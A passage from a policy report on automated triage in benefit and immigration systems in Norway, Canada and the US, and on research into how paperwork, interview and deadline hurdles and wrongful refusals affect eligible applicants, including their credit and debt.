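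The program doesn't seem to have made other people wait much longer. Claims without a flag took 95 days on average in both 2015 and 2018, then 100 days in 2019 and 113 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the agencies. One would expect little effect, since only about 7 percent of claims move ahead of the others. The bigger worry is very sick people whom the model misses. In 2015 the ordinary route handled nearly 17 times as many adult claims as the quick one, so the 4.5 percent of its successful claimants who died could be a lot of people. Nobody could have predicted all of those deaths from the applications, but a flag might have helped some of those people.

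Canada's software goes further, because it makes part of the decision. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister, explains that models have helped sort visitor-visa applications from China and India since 2018 and from everywhere else since January 2022. If an application is routine, the software can approve the applicant's eligibility. An officer then assesses admissibility, which includes security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer assesses eligibility as well. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* also lists programs in which software can give final approval, such as the electronic travel authorization for visitors who don't need a visa.

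IRCC reported in 2022 that the system made the eligibility assessment 87 percent faster for simple files. That figure doesn't cover the rest of an applicant's wait, or complicated files. As a check, IRCC has officers fully review some of the applications that the software would approve. This is a good way to find wrongful approvals. To find wrongful rejections, IRCC would have to recheck refusals among the applications that the software did not approve.

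Norway's child benefit relies on software the most. Any parent who legally lives in Norway and cares for a child under 18 can get it, whatever their income. Larsson and Haldar explain that since 1998 the welfare agency, Nav, has created a claim when a newborn appears in the national resident register. Nav notifies the parent, who can report a mistake, and caseworkers check new claims for irregularities. If nobody objects, payments start the month after the birth without the parent having to fill in a form.

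Parents outside the standard case have to apply, including parents whose child was born abroad, mothers who are not registered as living in Norway, foster parents, and couples in which the father has received child benefit for other children. Single parents must also apply if they want the higher rate, which is the amount for one more child than they have, according to the Ministry of Children and Families' *Child benefit*. In 2019, 36,583 people received the benefit automatically and 16,840, or 31.5 percent, received it after applying. That share has grown since Nav built the system, because more foreign workers have moved to Norway.

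Université Laval's *L'accès inégal aux services publics en ligne* summarizes Larsson's study of 109,724 Norwegian claims from 2018. Only 2.2 percent of claims on the automatic route were rejected, compared with 13.3 percent on the manual one. Manual applicants were also more than twice as likely to have to apply more than once, and about 16 percent of their cases were incomplete after one application. Automatic awards were less common where more households had incomes below 60 percent of the median. This pattern across groups of households doesn't prove that the poorer families were the ones who had to apply, but it is a worrying sign for a benefit meant to help with the cost of raising children.

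Norway doesn't follow the approve-only principle everywhere. According to Nav, the software can sometimes deny all or part of an application for certain other benefits, such as unemployment pay. Applicants have the right to ask for a caseworker instead.

### Do the refusals move to the slow route?

The main argument for approve-only automation is that a software mistake is less likely to leave an eligible person with nothing. If the software fails to recognize that Hale qualifies, his application goes to a caseworker, who can still approve it. If it wrongly approves his neighbor, the government loses money. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares six American systems and argues that whether such a system mainly supports or controls people depends above all on who bears the burden of its errors. Approve-only automation puts more of that burden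 on the government, but not all of it, because Hale still has to wait and someone who gets money by mistake may have to pay it back.

Larsson and Haldar argue that an automatic benefit can achieve at most two of three goals: reaching everyone who is eligible, paying no one who isn't, and leaving lawmakers free to write rules that don't suit computers. Nav chose to avoid wrong payments, so some eligible parents have to apply. The trade-off may be less severe in practice, because Nav could create the claim automatically and ask separated parents only where the child lives.

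The main objection to approve-only automation is that all refusals then happen in the slow route. In the example of 1,000 applications from the start of the report, 600 came from eligible people, and the office wrongly rejected 90 of them, or 15 percent. If software now correctly approves 400 of the eligible people immediately and sends everyone else to caseworkers, the slow route will contain 200 eligible people and 400 ineligible ones. If the caseworkers still wrongly reject 15 percent of eligible people, they will wrongly reject only 30 instead of 90.

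Before triage, most of the applicants caseworkers saw were eligible, but now they see twice as many ineligible people as eligible ones. They may begin to assume that anyone who reaches them probably doesn't qualify, and examine each file with that in mind. If they start to wrongly reject 25 percent of the eligible people they see, there will be 50 false rejections. That is still far fewer than the 90 before triage, so the office would report a great improvement. Yet if everyone had the same 15 percent risk of wrongful rejection before, the risk for an eligible person in the slow route would have risen to 25 percent.

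The Norwegian rejection rates fit this worry but don't prove it. More rejections are likely on the manual route even if caseworkers treat everyone perfectly, because the people who have to apply are those whose eligibility is doubtful. The data also couldn't separate people whom Nav rejected from people who never finished applying.

In Canada, the argument is about whether the software influences the officers. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a University of Toronto study that compared IRCC's official assessment of its triage system with thousands of Reddit posts about immigration. In the posts, applicants compared bank balances and waiting times to guess how the department had treated them. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, says applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage category. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, argues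 that officers who see a high-risk flag tend to look for reasons to refuse. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application.

IRCC responds that it trains officers to assess every application fairly, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider. According to Meurrens Law, a Canadian court has also held that using algorithms to process applications isn't unfair in itself.

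None of this establishes how often triage leads to a wrongful refusal. People who post on Reddit may have had worse experiences than most, and Ziaie Moayyed has seen risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of files. But written reasons help less than IRCC suggests, because an applicant who never learns their triage category can't show that it affected the officer's decision.

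### Automated claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays benefits to disabled veterans and to the families of veterans who have died. In November 2026 the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism published an investigation of the VA's automation. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees say a tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials.

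The department had already defended its use of automation to Congress. According to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, an official testified that the system only compiles information, that people make the decisions, and that automation "will not deny a claim." Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the department, made a similar point to The War Horse about Automated Decision Support, one of the department's main tools for speeding up claims. He said that gathering and making sense of evidence takes up most of the time a claim is pending, and that the program doesn't decide a veteran's disability rating.

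Employees' accounts are good evidence of how things go wrong but weaker evidence of how often they do. The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has measured errors in some narrower systems. Two of its reviews contradict the claim that automation never makes decisions.

One review covered claims for the cost of burying a veteran. The system handled most burial and plot allowances correctly, MeriTalk reports, but it mishandled an estimated 79 percent of claims for transporting the body. It denied some transportation claims that it should have sent to a claims processor. Across all the claims, errors led to underpayments on about 2,000 of 12,500, or 16 percent. The review period ended in March 2024, so the department may have fixed this since. An approve-only design can fail in this way because software decides which claims go to a person, and a mistake in that rule may keep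 a claim from reaching anyone who could notice the error.

The other review, VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), covered payments to survivors. According to Task & Purpose, the software extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies rules to generate a decision. The inspector general found that at least 2 percent of decisions had legal errors, leading to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. At least 8,000 decisions or letters also left out findings in the claimant's favor and had problems such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. According to VA OIG, the software processed some claims without any human involvement, and the department reviewed the quality of automated claims less rigorously than that of ordinary ones.

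The department's quality staff agreed that these were errors. The department objected to any suggestion that it should use identical checklists to review automated and manual claims, and the inspector general replied that it wasn't asking for that. A 2 percent rate of legal errors may be no worse than the rate for caseworkers. But automated rules repeat the same mistake on every similar claim until someone corrects them, so careful review is at least as important for automated claims as for manual ones.

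Automation may not be the only cause of the department's errors. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links wrongful denials and inaccurate decisions to the department's push to clear its backlog. An employee with too many claims is more likely to make mistakes, with or without software, and has less time to catch the software's mistakes.

### How staff come to rely on a flag

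In 2023 the inspector general reviewed 60 high-blood-pressure claims that the department had handled with automation and found wrong decisions in more than a quarter of them, Fox News reports. One problem was that the software's evidence summaries lacked context. MOAA's *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors* explains that a summary might not show whether a reading came from an emergency room, where stress can raise a patient's blood pressure. The department says people made the final decisions. If so, they didn't catch all of these problems.

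Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can be reasonable. If 95 of the last 100 flags were right, a caseworker who investigates the next one thoroughly will probably waste an hour, and with only two minutes per file she doesn't have time to do it anyway. She may also expect more blame for clearing a flagged applicant who turns out to be lying than for refusing an honest one. Her manager will ask why she ignored the warning in the first case, but she will probably never hear about the second if the applicant gives up.

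How much protection human review provides depends heavily on whether reviewers dismiss false flags. Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumes that they do, and Michigan's case-reading tool relies on specialists to do so. Suppose an office gets 100 flags, of which 20 are false. If reviewers accept half of the false ones because they trust the software, 10 households will have to answer questions about errors that don't exist, and some may lose their benefits.

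Dedyaev cites Green's survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that this oversight often fails to give people real control, and a reviewer's approval can make the software's output seem more legitimate than it is. Requiring a signature is therefore much easier than making sure the reviewer examines the case.

The best test with actual benefits staff is a randomized trial by Magesh and colleagues with the people who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The AI system suggested issues to follow up and drafted questions for the worker and the employer, which staff could edit. Staff rated the system highly, and the questions were much better than those in the state's past records. But staff without AI in the same trial did just as well and just as quickly. The trial shows that staff can like a tool that isn't helping them, so an office can't rely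 on their opinions to find out whether they trust the tool too much. The trial didn't test risk flags, and newer AI models might write better questions.

Agencies can reduce automation bias by not showing the flag to the person who decides. Canada does this with a tool that uses patterns from past cases of confirmed misuse, such as fraudulent documents, to identify new applications that may need verification. According to IRCC, the tool's output doesn't go directly to the officers deciding those applications. The department also teaches officers that an application isn't suspect just because the software didn't approve it automatically.

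A benefits office could do something similar. If its software flags one of Hale's payslips as questionable, the office could send the caseworker a request to confirm the amount with his employer, without a risk score or a red label. She would know what to check but would have to decide for herself whether Hale qualifies.

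## Who drops out when paperwork is added

Whenever an office asks for one more document, some applicants don't send it. The extra request saves money and does little harm if most of them don't qualify or could easily manage without the benefit, but it takes food money from the people who need it most if most of them are like Boyd. Economists have argued for both possibilities and tested them in studies of forms, interviews, deadlines and office closures. None of the main experiments involved AI, but some of the hurdles in them are very similar to an automated request for documents.

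### The argument that hassle improves targeting

In 1982 the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that an inconvenient application could help direct benefits to those who need them. An office can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose a form takes everyone three hours. Boyd makes $15 an hour, so she gives up $45 worth of time to fill it out. Another applicant could make $40 an hour but works few enough hours to qualify, so he would give up $120 worth. If the benefit is worth $100 to each of them, Boyd applies and he doesn't. Deshpande and Li explain in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that in this model, the gain from better targeting more than makes up for the time lost to forms.

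Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, set out what the argument requires. Put simply, a person applies if

(1 + *ε*)*B* > *Λκ* + *c*

Here *B* is the benefit and *ε* is the person's error in estimating it. *Λ* is the size of the hurdle, *κ* is how heavily it weighs on that type of person, and *c* is whatever else makes applying unpleasant. The argument holds only if *κ* is larger for people who can earn more and *ε* is zero, so that people know what the benefit is worth and decide sensibly whether to apply.

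The argument also depends on the assumption that people choose to drop out, but someone who never received the office's letter hasn't weighed the benefit against the effort.

Even if all of this is true, the man who could make $40 an hour was legally entitled to the benefit. A well-targeted hurdle still lowers take-up, and if he gives up after applying, his case is a false rejection.

### Why the neediest might give up first

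Christensen and co-authors, who study public administration, argue that poverty, illness and stress make people less able to deal with paperwork. If so, the circumstances that make someone need help also make it harder to claim. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite a similar argument by Mullainathan and Shafir that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax", which makes poor people more likely to miss out on things well worth doing, such as claiming a benefit.

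One way this could happen is through *κ*. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model can give the opposite result if the hurdle requires mental effort instead of time. A confusing form might take the man an hour, which costs him $40. If it takes Boyd eight hours of searching and phone calls between shifts, it costs her $120, so he applies and she gives up.

It could also happen through *ε*. If Boyd wrongly believes the benefit is worth only $40 to her, she won't spend even $45 worth of time on a simple form.

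Theory alone therefore can't tell an office whom its paperwork removes. That depends on the hurdle and on the people who face it.

### Before people apply

Some of the best evidence for the targeting argument comes from a 2016 experiment in Pennsylvania. It covered 31,888 people aged 60 and over who had Medicaid, the public health coverage for people with low incomes, but not SNAP. Most of them probably qualified for SNAP. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo randomly divided them into three equal groups. One group got a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a state number to call. Another got nearly the same letter with the number of a nonprofit, whose staff would fill in the application and help collect the documents. The last group got nothing.

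Within nine months, 6 percent of the people who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got only the letter and 18 percent of those who got the letter and the offer of help.

The people who enrolled because of the letters were less needy. SNAP pays less to households with more income, and the average enrollee received $146 a month in the group that got no letter and $101 in the group offered help. These averages imply that the people who enrolled only because of the help received roughly $80. Enrollees in the two letter groups also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The hassle of applying had mostly kept out people with less to gain, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

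But poorer people also enrolled more when they were offered help. The share of people who enrolled and received $194 a month, the maximum for someone living alone, was about 1 in 100 in the group that got no help and about 2.5 in 100 in the group offered it. Targeting got worse only because enrollment rose even faster among people who were better off.

The experiment also partly supports the other side. About 70 percent of the people who got letters never called, and by the same measures they were needier than the callers. Letters offering help do little for people who have stopped opening their mail. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found signs that people underestimated what they would gain from applying, and that the neediest underestimated it most.

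An experiment in Indonesia supports the targeting argument more directly. Alatas and colleagues compared a welfare program that enrolled households automatically with one that made them apply in person. According to Deshpande and Li, having to apply mostly screened out higher-income households.

Deshpande and Li found the opposite when they studied 118 closings of local Social Security Administration offices in the United States. Staff in these offices help people file disability claims but don't make the medical decision. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. The closings reduced applications by 10 percent and the number of people awarded benefits by 16 percent. Both effects lasted at least two years.

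After the closings, the share of applications that succeeded fell by about 7% (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). It would have risen if the closings had mostly discouraged people who didn't qualify. For example, if examiners used to receive 100 applications and approve 50, they would now receive 90 and approve 42. People with little education and low earnings were among the most likely to be discouraged from applying. Some of the fall in approvals might have come from applications with less evidence, since people had less help gathering it, but that would also hurt people who qualify.

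Deshpande and Li estimate that longer drives explain only 4 percent of the lost applications, while crowding at the remaining offices explains 54 percent and other difficulties of switching offices explain the rest. Document requests can cause crowding too. If a program sends thousands of extra letters, the people who receive them will call the office, and everyone will wait longer to get through.

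Whether the closings improved targeting also depends on who should receive disability benefits. Under the current standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society $5.40 for every dollar saved. But the effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions. If only the most severely disabled people deserved benefits, the closings would have done more good than harm.

### Between applying and getting a decision

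People who have filed an application already know about the program and usually think they qualify. They can still fail at a mandatory step, such as attending an interview or proving income, which Kim, Herd and colleagues call an administrative checkpoint in *Administrative Checkpoints, Burdens, and Human-Centered Design*. Unlike a long wait, which is unpleasant, a missed checkpoint ends the application.

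*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) covers SNAP applications submitted to Los Angeles County between October 2018 and May 2019 through GetCalFresh, a website run by the nonprofit Code for America. The county approved 43.5 percent of them. It denied 33.7 percent because of a missed interview and 8.3 percent because of missing proof of income, and found only 6.5 percent ineligible.

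Some people who missed a step would have been ineligible anyway. The county denied 12.7 percent of applicants with a job for missing proof of income, compared with 4.4 percent of those without one, probably because people without jobs have no payslips to send. Applicants with jobs also missed more interviews, and the county more often found them over the income limit. This partly fits the targeting argument, because people with jobs tend to have more money. But even among households that qualified for expedited service, many of which had almost no income or savings, missed interviews ended 29 percent of applications.

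The interview was easy to miss. The county mailed each applicant a date and time without asking when they were free. A caseworker then called up to three times, sometimes from a blocked number. Someone like Boyd could easily be at work during all three calls. People who tried to reschedule often had trouble reaching the office.

From October 2020 to May 2021, Giannella and colleagues tested a more flexible interview process on 64,798 GetCalFresh applications. They randomly chose three-quarters of the applicants and sent them a number they could call to do the interview when it suited them, including on Saturdays and until 7:30 on weekday evenings. The others got the usual messages telling them to expect a call. The county still scheduled an interview for everyone and called those who hadn't used the new line. It also kept all its eligibility checks, so nobody could get benefits without an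 interview.

| Time since application | Approved with the usual process | Effect of offering the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 13.7% | +13.9 points |
| 10 days | 26.0% | +12.1 points |
| 30 days (the deadline) | 48.7% | +6.2 points |
| 60 days | 58.3% | +2.9 points |
| 150 days | 61.5% | +2.2 points |

By the deadline, the offer had raised approvals by about six percentage points, even though only 53 percent of the people who got the phone number called it. The gap then narrowed because many people in the comparison group reapplied or got the county to reopen their case. Of the six additional people per 100 who had benefits by the deadline, roughly four would have gotten them later anyway, and two would still have had no benefits after five months. An extra month of benefits was worth about $450 to a household.

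The long-term effect may be larger than two in 100. Anyone who reapplied during the experiment went through the random draw again, so people in the comparison group had a 75 percent chance of getting the phone number on their second try.

The results give little support to the idea that missed interviews screen out people with less need. The offer of an easier interview raised participation over five months by 3.2 percentage points among households that qualified for expedited service and by 1.1 points among the rest. The effect did not differ reliably by income, savings, employment, housing or language. The whole gain came from households that appeared eligible from their own answers, so there was no sign that the easier interview let in more people who didn't qualify.

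Both comparisons have weaknesses. The phone number may have helped expedited applicants more because the county normally interviews them within three days and others within ten. An estimate based on people's own answers would miss a second job that someone left off the form.

A new phone line could also have helped some applicants by taking caseworkers away from others. When an office joined the experiment, the approval rate among its applicants without the number fell by 1.6 percentage points. That could be chance, but the true fall could also be almost 4 points. But when calls rose to three or four times their usual level in December 2020, the benefit to applicants didn't noticeably shrink.

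The pandemic may have made the Los Angeles applicants unusual, but Kim and colleagues got a similar result in a trial with 1,554 SNAP applicants in Boulder County, Colorado. Texts that reminded people about the interview and said they could do it at any time raised approvals by 6 to 7 percentage points compared with a mailed reminder.

Giannella and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing the interview didn't change the approval rate, which is a reason not to simply abolish interviews. Their explanation is that caseworkers also use interviews to sort out problems in an application, so removing them helps some people and leads to new procedural denials for others.

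Making it easier to send documents has had less effect so far. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *A text campaign encouraging the use of a redesigned document uploader* reports a trial in which a simpler upload page cut denials for incomplete information by 1.1 percentage points but did not clearly change enrollment. If that was because the additional people who sent their documents were ineligible, the old page had been screening out people who should have been denied anyway.

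The trial doesn't settle that, though. The Office of Evaluation Sciences also suggests that other obstacles in the application process may have remained. For example, the new page didn't help people find their documents, so it wouldn't have helped Boyd, who couldn't get into her employer's payroll website.

Adding a requirement can have a larger effect than making an existing one slightly easier. SNAP limits many adults without disabilities or children to three months of benefits in three years unless they meet a work requirement. In *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Cook, Cox and East (2026) estimated the requirement's effect using the exemption for people aged 50 and over and the waivers that the government sometimes granted to everyone else. They found that the requirement significantly increased both procedural denials and denials overall. In a shorter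 article, Cook and colleagues found that removing the requirement in a mountain-plains state reduced procedural denials.

Some of the additional denials may have been correct, because some people didn't meet the work requirement. But the increase in procedural denials suggests that the paperwork itself stopped people. Some of them could have worked enough hours but been unable to prove it, which would make their denials false rejections. A procedural denial doesn't show how much the person needed the benefit, so the result is better evidence of how many people drop out than of whether the right ones do.

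### When people have to renew

The clearest evidence that deadlines remove eligible people comes from San Francisco's SNAP program. To renew, recipients must submit a form and documents and complete an interview by the last day of a particular month. The county spread the interviews across the month to even out the workload, in an order that was as good as random. Someone with an interview on the 2nd had about four weeks to reschedule or find a missing document, while someone with an interview on the 27th had only a few days.

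Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied 39,702 benefit renewals and found that people with the latest interview dates were 11 percentage points, or 22 percent, less likely to renew than people with the earliest. Ineligibility alone can't explain this gap, because eligibility doesn't depend on the interview date. Those who failed to renew because of a late date lost nearly $600 in benefits on average over the next year. Most of them soon got back on the program, but a quarter stayed off it for at least a year.

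People with late interview dates were just as likely as those with early ones to complete the first interview they attempted, but those who missed it had less time to arrange another. The same would apply to a document request, since an applicant who sends the wrong page on the last day has no time to send the right one.

Homonoff and Somerville initially concluded that late dates worsened targeting, because the long-term losses fell mainly on people who had been receiving the maximum benefit, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. The later journal version of *Program Recertification Costs* concluded more mildly that the people who lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average participant. By either account, the deadline did not screen out people who needed the benefit less.

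Many of those who failed to renew probably still qualified. According to Homonoff's summary for NBER, 94 percent had earnings below the limit and about two-thirds had no wages. The wage records don't include other income, such as Social Security, so some may have been over the limit.

In 2006, Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process cases for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF, a cash benefit for poor families. This changed how the state handled both applications and renewals, though it kept the final decision on eligibility. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how the new system worked and how it affected enrollment.

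From October 2007, the state moved 59 of its 92 counties to the system in stages. People there had dealt with a local caseworker who knew their case. Now they applied online or through a call center, where they got a different operator each time. Workers picked up individual tasks from a computerized queue. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so people had to resubmit documents that the office held only on paper. One missing document was enough for a denial, and the notices didn't explain what was wrong. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Workers who fell behind sometimes recommended denying a case early to make their work appear on time.

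The state's later lawsuit against IBM includes the case of a woman with terminal cancer who missed a renewal interview because she was in the hospital. She had called to explain, but she still lost her Medicaid and then her SNAP benefits. She badly needed the help but could not manage the steps required to keep it.

Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009, leaving 33 counties that never switched. Wu and Meyer used all but the two largest of these as a comparison group. One year after a county switched, enrollment was 15 percent lower in SNAP, 24 percent lower in TANF and 4 percent lower in Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009, but four years later Medicaid enrollment in the affected counties was still 2 percent lower.

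The three programs differed so much mainly because of how often people had to renew. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. Wu and Meyer checked this by looking only at people who had been receiving all three benefits. Over three years, TANF enrollment in this group fell by 11.5 percent and SNAP enrollment by 4.2 percent, while Medicaid enrollment barely changed. These were the same people, so differences in income or education can't explain the gap.

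Wu and Meyer also found that the system removed people with lower incomes, less education and more disability at renewal, but kept out less needy people among new applicants. They argue that hassle drives away both people who barely need the benefit, who decide it isn't worth the trouble, and people in the worst circumstances, who can't cope. The first group is common among new applicants, but many of them never enroll and so never reach a renewal. An office that looked only at the average need of its recipients could miss both effects.

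Unrath studied a quarterly report that SNAP recipients had to file. The frequent checks may have mostly deterred people who earned more, but Unrath concludes that eliminating the report still improved overall welfare, because administering it cost more than the better targeting saved.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they differ in who was on the verge of dropping out. In Pennsylvania, 37 percent of the enrollees in the group offered help received only $16 a month. Not applying can be sensible for someone who expects so little. Fewer such people will remain among those who have already filled in a long form, and fewer still among those who have relied on the benefit for a year. This would explain why the Pennsylvania experiment and the Indiana results for new entrants support the targeting argument, while the San Francisco results and the Indiana results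 for renewals don't.

But the stage can't be the whole explanation, because closing Social Security offices also affected people who hadn't yet applied, and it deterred many who qualified. The type of hurdle probably matters too. Closing an office takes help away from the people who depend on it, often those with the least education. In Pennsylvania, the researchers offered additional help, but people had to read a letter and make a call to get it, and those best able to do that were probably not the ones struggling most.

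The main difficulty with a fixed appointment is being free and near a phone at a given hour, more than the time it takes. A salaried worker can step out of a meeting, while Boyd might lose pay or annoy her manager if she answers a call in the warehouse. Nichols and Zeckhauser assume that better-paid people lose more by giving up an hour, but for a call in the middle of a shift, the lower-paid worker may well lose more.

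The studies also measure need differently. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo mainly use the size of the benefit and people's health. Deshpande and Li use education, earnings and whether examiners would have approved the claim. Wu and Meyer use several measures, including past income and disability. These measures can give different results for the same person. Marcus Hale, with his two part-time jobs and his bicycle repairs, would get a smaller benefit than someone with no income. Losing him would therefore look like good targeting if need were judged by the size of the benefit, even though he was eligible and lost help because he had too many payslips to collect.

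### Which hurdles resemble an automated document request

An automated request requires a specific document by a deadline, usually after someone has applied or when they renew. The upload trial is the closest match. Indiana's system is also similar because it lost documents and sent vague notices, as are the Los Angeles denials for missing proof of income. The San Francisco study involved interviews, but it helps show the effect of a short deadline. The outreach letters in Pennsylvania and the office closures are less similar because they affected whether people applied at all.

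None of these hurdles involved AI. Indiana relied on call centers and scanned documents, and a modern program that reads documents well might lose far fewer of them. Indiana's 15 percent drop in SNAP enrollment therefore can't be used to forecast the effect of an AI completeness check. But a person who has ten days to find a payslip faces much the same problem whether the request came from a caseworker or a program.

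*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programs but could increase errors in more complex ones. The study doesn't measure who drops out.

The targeting argument is weakest when the program requests a document by mistake. Suppose Boyd has sent both payslips and the program wrongly marks one as missing. She has already done the work that was supposed to separate her from people who need the benefit less. The mistake has nothing to do with how much she needs the money, so if she gives up, the office loses an eligible applicant and learns nothing about her need.

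Automation also makes it easier to ask applicants for more information. A caseworker who has to write every request herself has a reason to overlook a trivial gap, but a program can send a thousand letters with almost no work by staff. The losses then add up over several requests, much as false flags do over several documents. If 5 percent of eligible people fail to answer each request, and the failures are independent, about 19 percent would drop out over four requests, even though each request looks reasonable.

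## What each error costs and who pays

If the office wrongly refuses Teresa Boyd, she loses her food benefits, and other people may be affected too. Her sister may lend her cash, her landlord may get the rent late, and a caseworker will have to process a second application if she tries again. If the office wrongly approves her neighbor, taxpayers lose money, and the neighbor may later have to pay it back.

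A ledger with four payers can track these costs. Taxes also cover the agency's costs, but those costs need their own row because other applicants wait while caseworkers fix errors.

| Who pays | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | Lost or late benefits, debt, time spent reapplying or appealing, distrust of the office | Repayment, and a penalty if the office decides it was fraud |
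| **Agency** | Second applications, appeals, lawsuits | Finding the error and collecting the money |
| **Taxpayers** | Nothing at first, since they keep the benefit | Money the office never recovers, including losses to organized fraud |
| **Third parties** | Loans from relatives, food parcels from charities, late rent | Help with repayment, and harm to eligible people if the program loses public support |

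### What happened to refused applicants' credit

Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2026), in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, measured the debt that follows a refusal. They returned to the two California experiments on SNAP interviews, in which Los Angeles gave some applicants a phone number and San Francisco gave early or late interview dates to people renewing their benefits.

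Neither experiment changed who was eligible. So if someone got benefits only because the interview was easier, the county had found them eligible, and they would otherwise have been wrongly rejected.

The researchers linked the SNAP records to a database of quarterly credit reports that covers everyone in California with a credit file. The organizations holding the data encrypted names, birth dates and Social Security numbers in the same way, so the researchers could match people without seeing who they were. They matched at least one household member in 92 percent of the 54,148 Los Angeles cases and 88 percent of the 26,482 San Francisco cases. All these households had incomes below 130 percent of the poverty line. Dropping people with gaps in their credit records left 50,522 people in Los Angeles. For San Francisco, the paper's text gives 24,223 people, but its results tables give 30,931.

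The researchers compared everyone who got the phone number with everyone who didn't, because approved and refused applicants differ in too many other ways to compare directly. In the second year, the people who got the number owed an average of $76 less on their credit cards. But the number had led to approval by the deadline for only about 6.7 more people in every 100. If it made no difference to anyone else's debt, those people must account for the whole gap, so they owed an average of $76 / 0.067, or roughly $1,130, less each.

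By the third year, the estimated effects of approval were as follows.

| | Los Angeles, before | Los Angeles, change | San Francisco, before | San Francisco, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card debt | $4,555 | −$1,945 | $1,955 | −$1,006 (could be chance) |
| At least 30 days behind on a card | 41.3% | −11.4 points | 20.2% | −11.5 points |
| At least 90 days behind on a card | 19.4% | −14.6 points | 8.9% | −12.0 points (weak evidence) |
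| Credit score | 632 | +19 (weak evidence) | 627 | +21 (could be chance) |

The effect on debt in Los Angeles grew from $143 in the first year to $1,131 in the second and $1,945 in the third. Homonoff and colleagues cite earlier research that would explain this growth. When people lose income, they first spend their cash, then borrow on their cards, and finally miss payments. Missed payments lower their credit scores, which can raise the interest on their next loan. The paper also cites an estimate that a score 10 points higher saves a borrower $45 to $70 a year, so 20 points would be worth about $90 to $140 a year.

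These figures are much less exact than they look. The true effect on debt in Los Angeles could plausibly be anywhere from about $400 to $3,500. In San Francisco, the estimated fall in serious delinquency is larger than the share of people who were seriously delinquent at the start. Delinquency rose during the study, which left more room for a fall, but the estimate may also be too high.

The method also assumes that the easier interview affected people's finances only by getting them approved. That seems reasonable, although talking about money with a caseworker might have helped some people by itself.

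A bigger complication is that losing SNAP seems to have led people to lose other benefits too. In San Francisco, those who kept SNAP because of an early interview were 37 percentage points more likely to be on Medicaid a year later, and 7 points more likely to receive TANF cash benefits. The study therefore measures the combined effect of losing SNAP and other benefits. An office estimating the harm from a SNAP refusal should count that combined effect, but it shouldn't assume that $300 of groceries alone would have the same effect.

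The study also misses some of the poorest people. In Los Angeles, the unmatched households had lower incomes than the matched ones, and 30 percent didn't use English as their main language, compared with 13 percent of the matched households. People with no credit file may also borrow from relatives, and credit reports don't record those loans.

An earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel 2025), included people who were probably ineligible. The July 2026 version leaves them out, and its results differ somewhat. The third-year effect on debt in Los Angeles fell from $2,436 to $1,945. The effect on being 30 days behind rose slightly in Los Angeles, from 10.1 to 11.4 points. In San Francisco it rose from 7.7 points, which could have been chance, to 11.5, which probably isn't. San Francisco's first-year effect on debt fell from about $500, with weak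 statistical support, to $418, with none.

The 2025 version found no effect on bankruptcies. The 2026 version drops that outcome from its main results and adds estimates of how many benefits people lost and of the effects on Medicaid and TANF. Both versions found that a refusal leads to more debt and more missed payments. But a figure that changes by $500 when the researchers change the sample shouldn't be treated as an exact cost.

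### The costs that reach other people

Plata-Nino (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *Food Insecurity, SNAP Program Integrity, and the Need for Evidence-Based Oversight* that when fewer people receive SNAP, more turn to food banks, charities, hospitals and local governments. Grocery stores also lose sales, since the average SNAP household gets about $341 a month to spend on food.

Wrongful SNAP refusals can also affect schools. Children in SNAP households automatically qualify for free school meals, and if enough of a school's pupils qualify this way, the school can offer free meals to everyone. A wrongly refused family can therefore lose free school meals as well as help with groceries, and enough refusals in one neighborhood could affect classmates whose parents never applied for anything. The testimony by Plata-Nino, who works for the anti-hunger group FRAC, describes how these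 losses spread but does not estimate how much one refusal adds.

A wrongful rejection adds to the agency's expenses because a refused applicant in Los Angeles who tries again has to resubmit everything, and staff have to check it all again. An appeal takes even more work. Taxpayers keep the money that would have gone to the applicant, so the rejection looks like a saving in the budget, which doesn't link it to the longer line at the food bank.

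### When the office wants its money back

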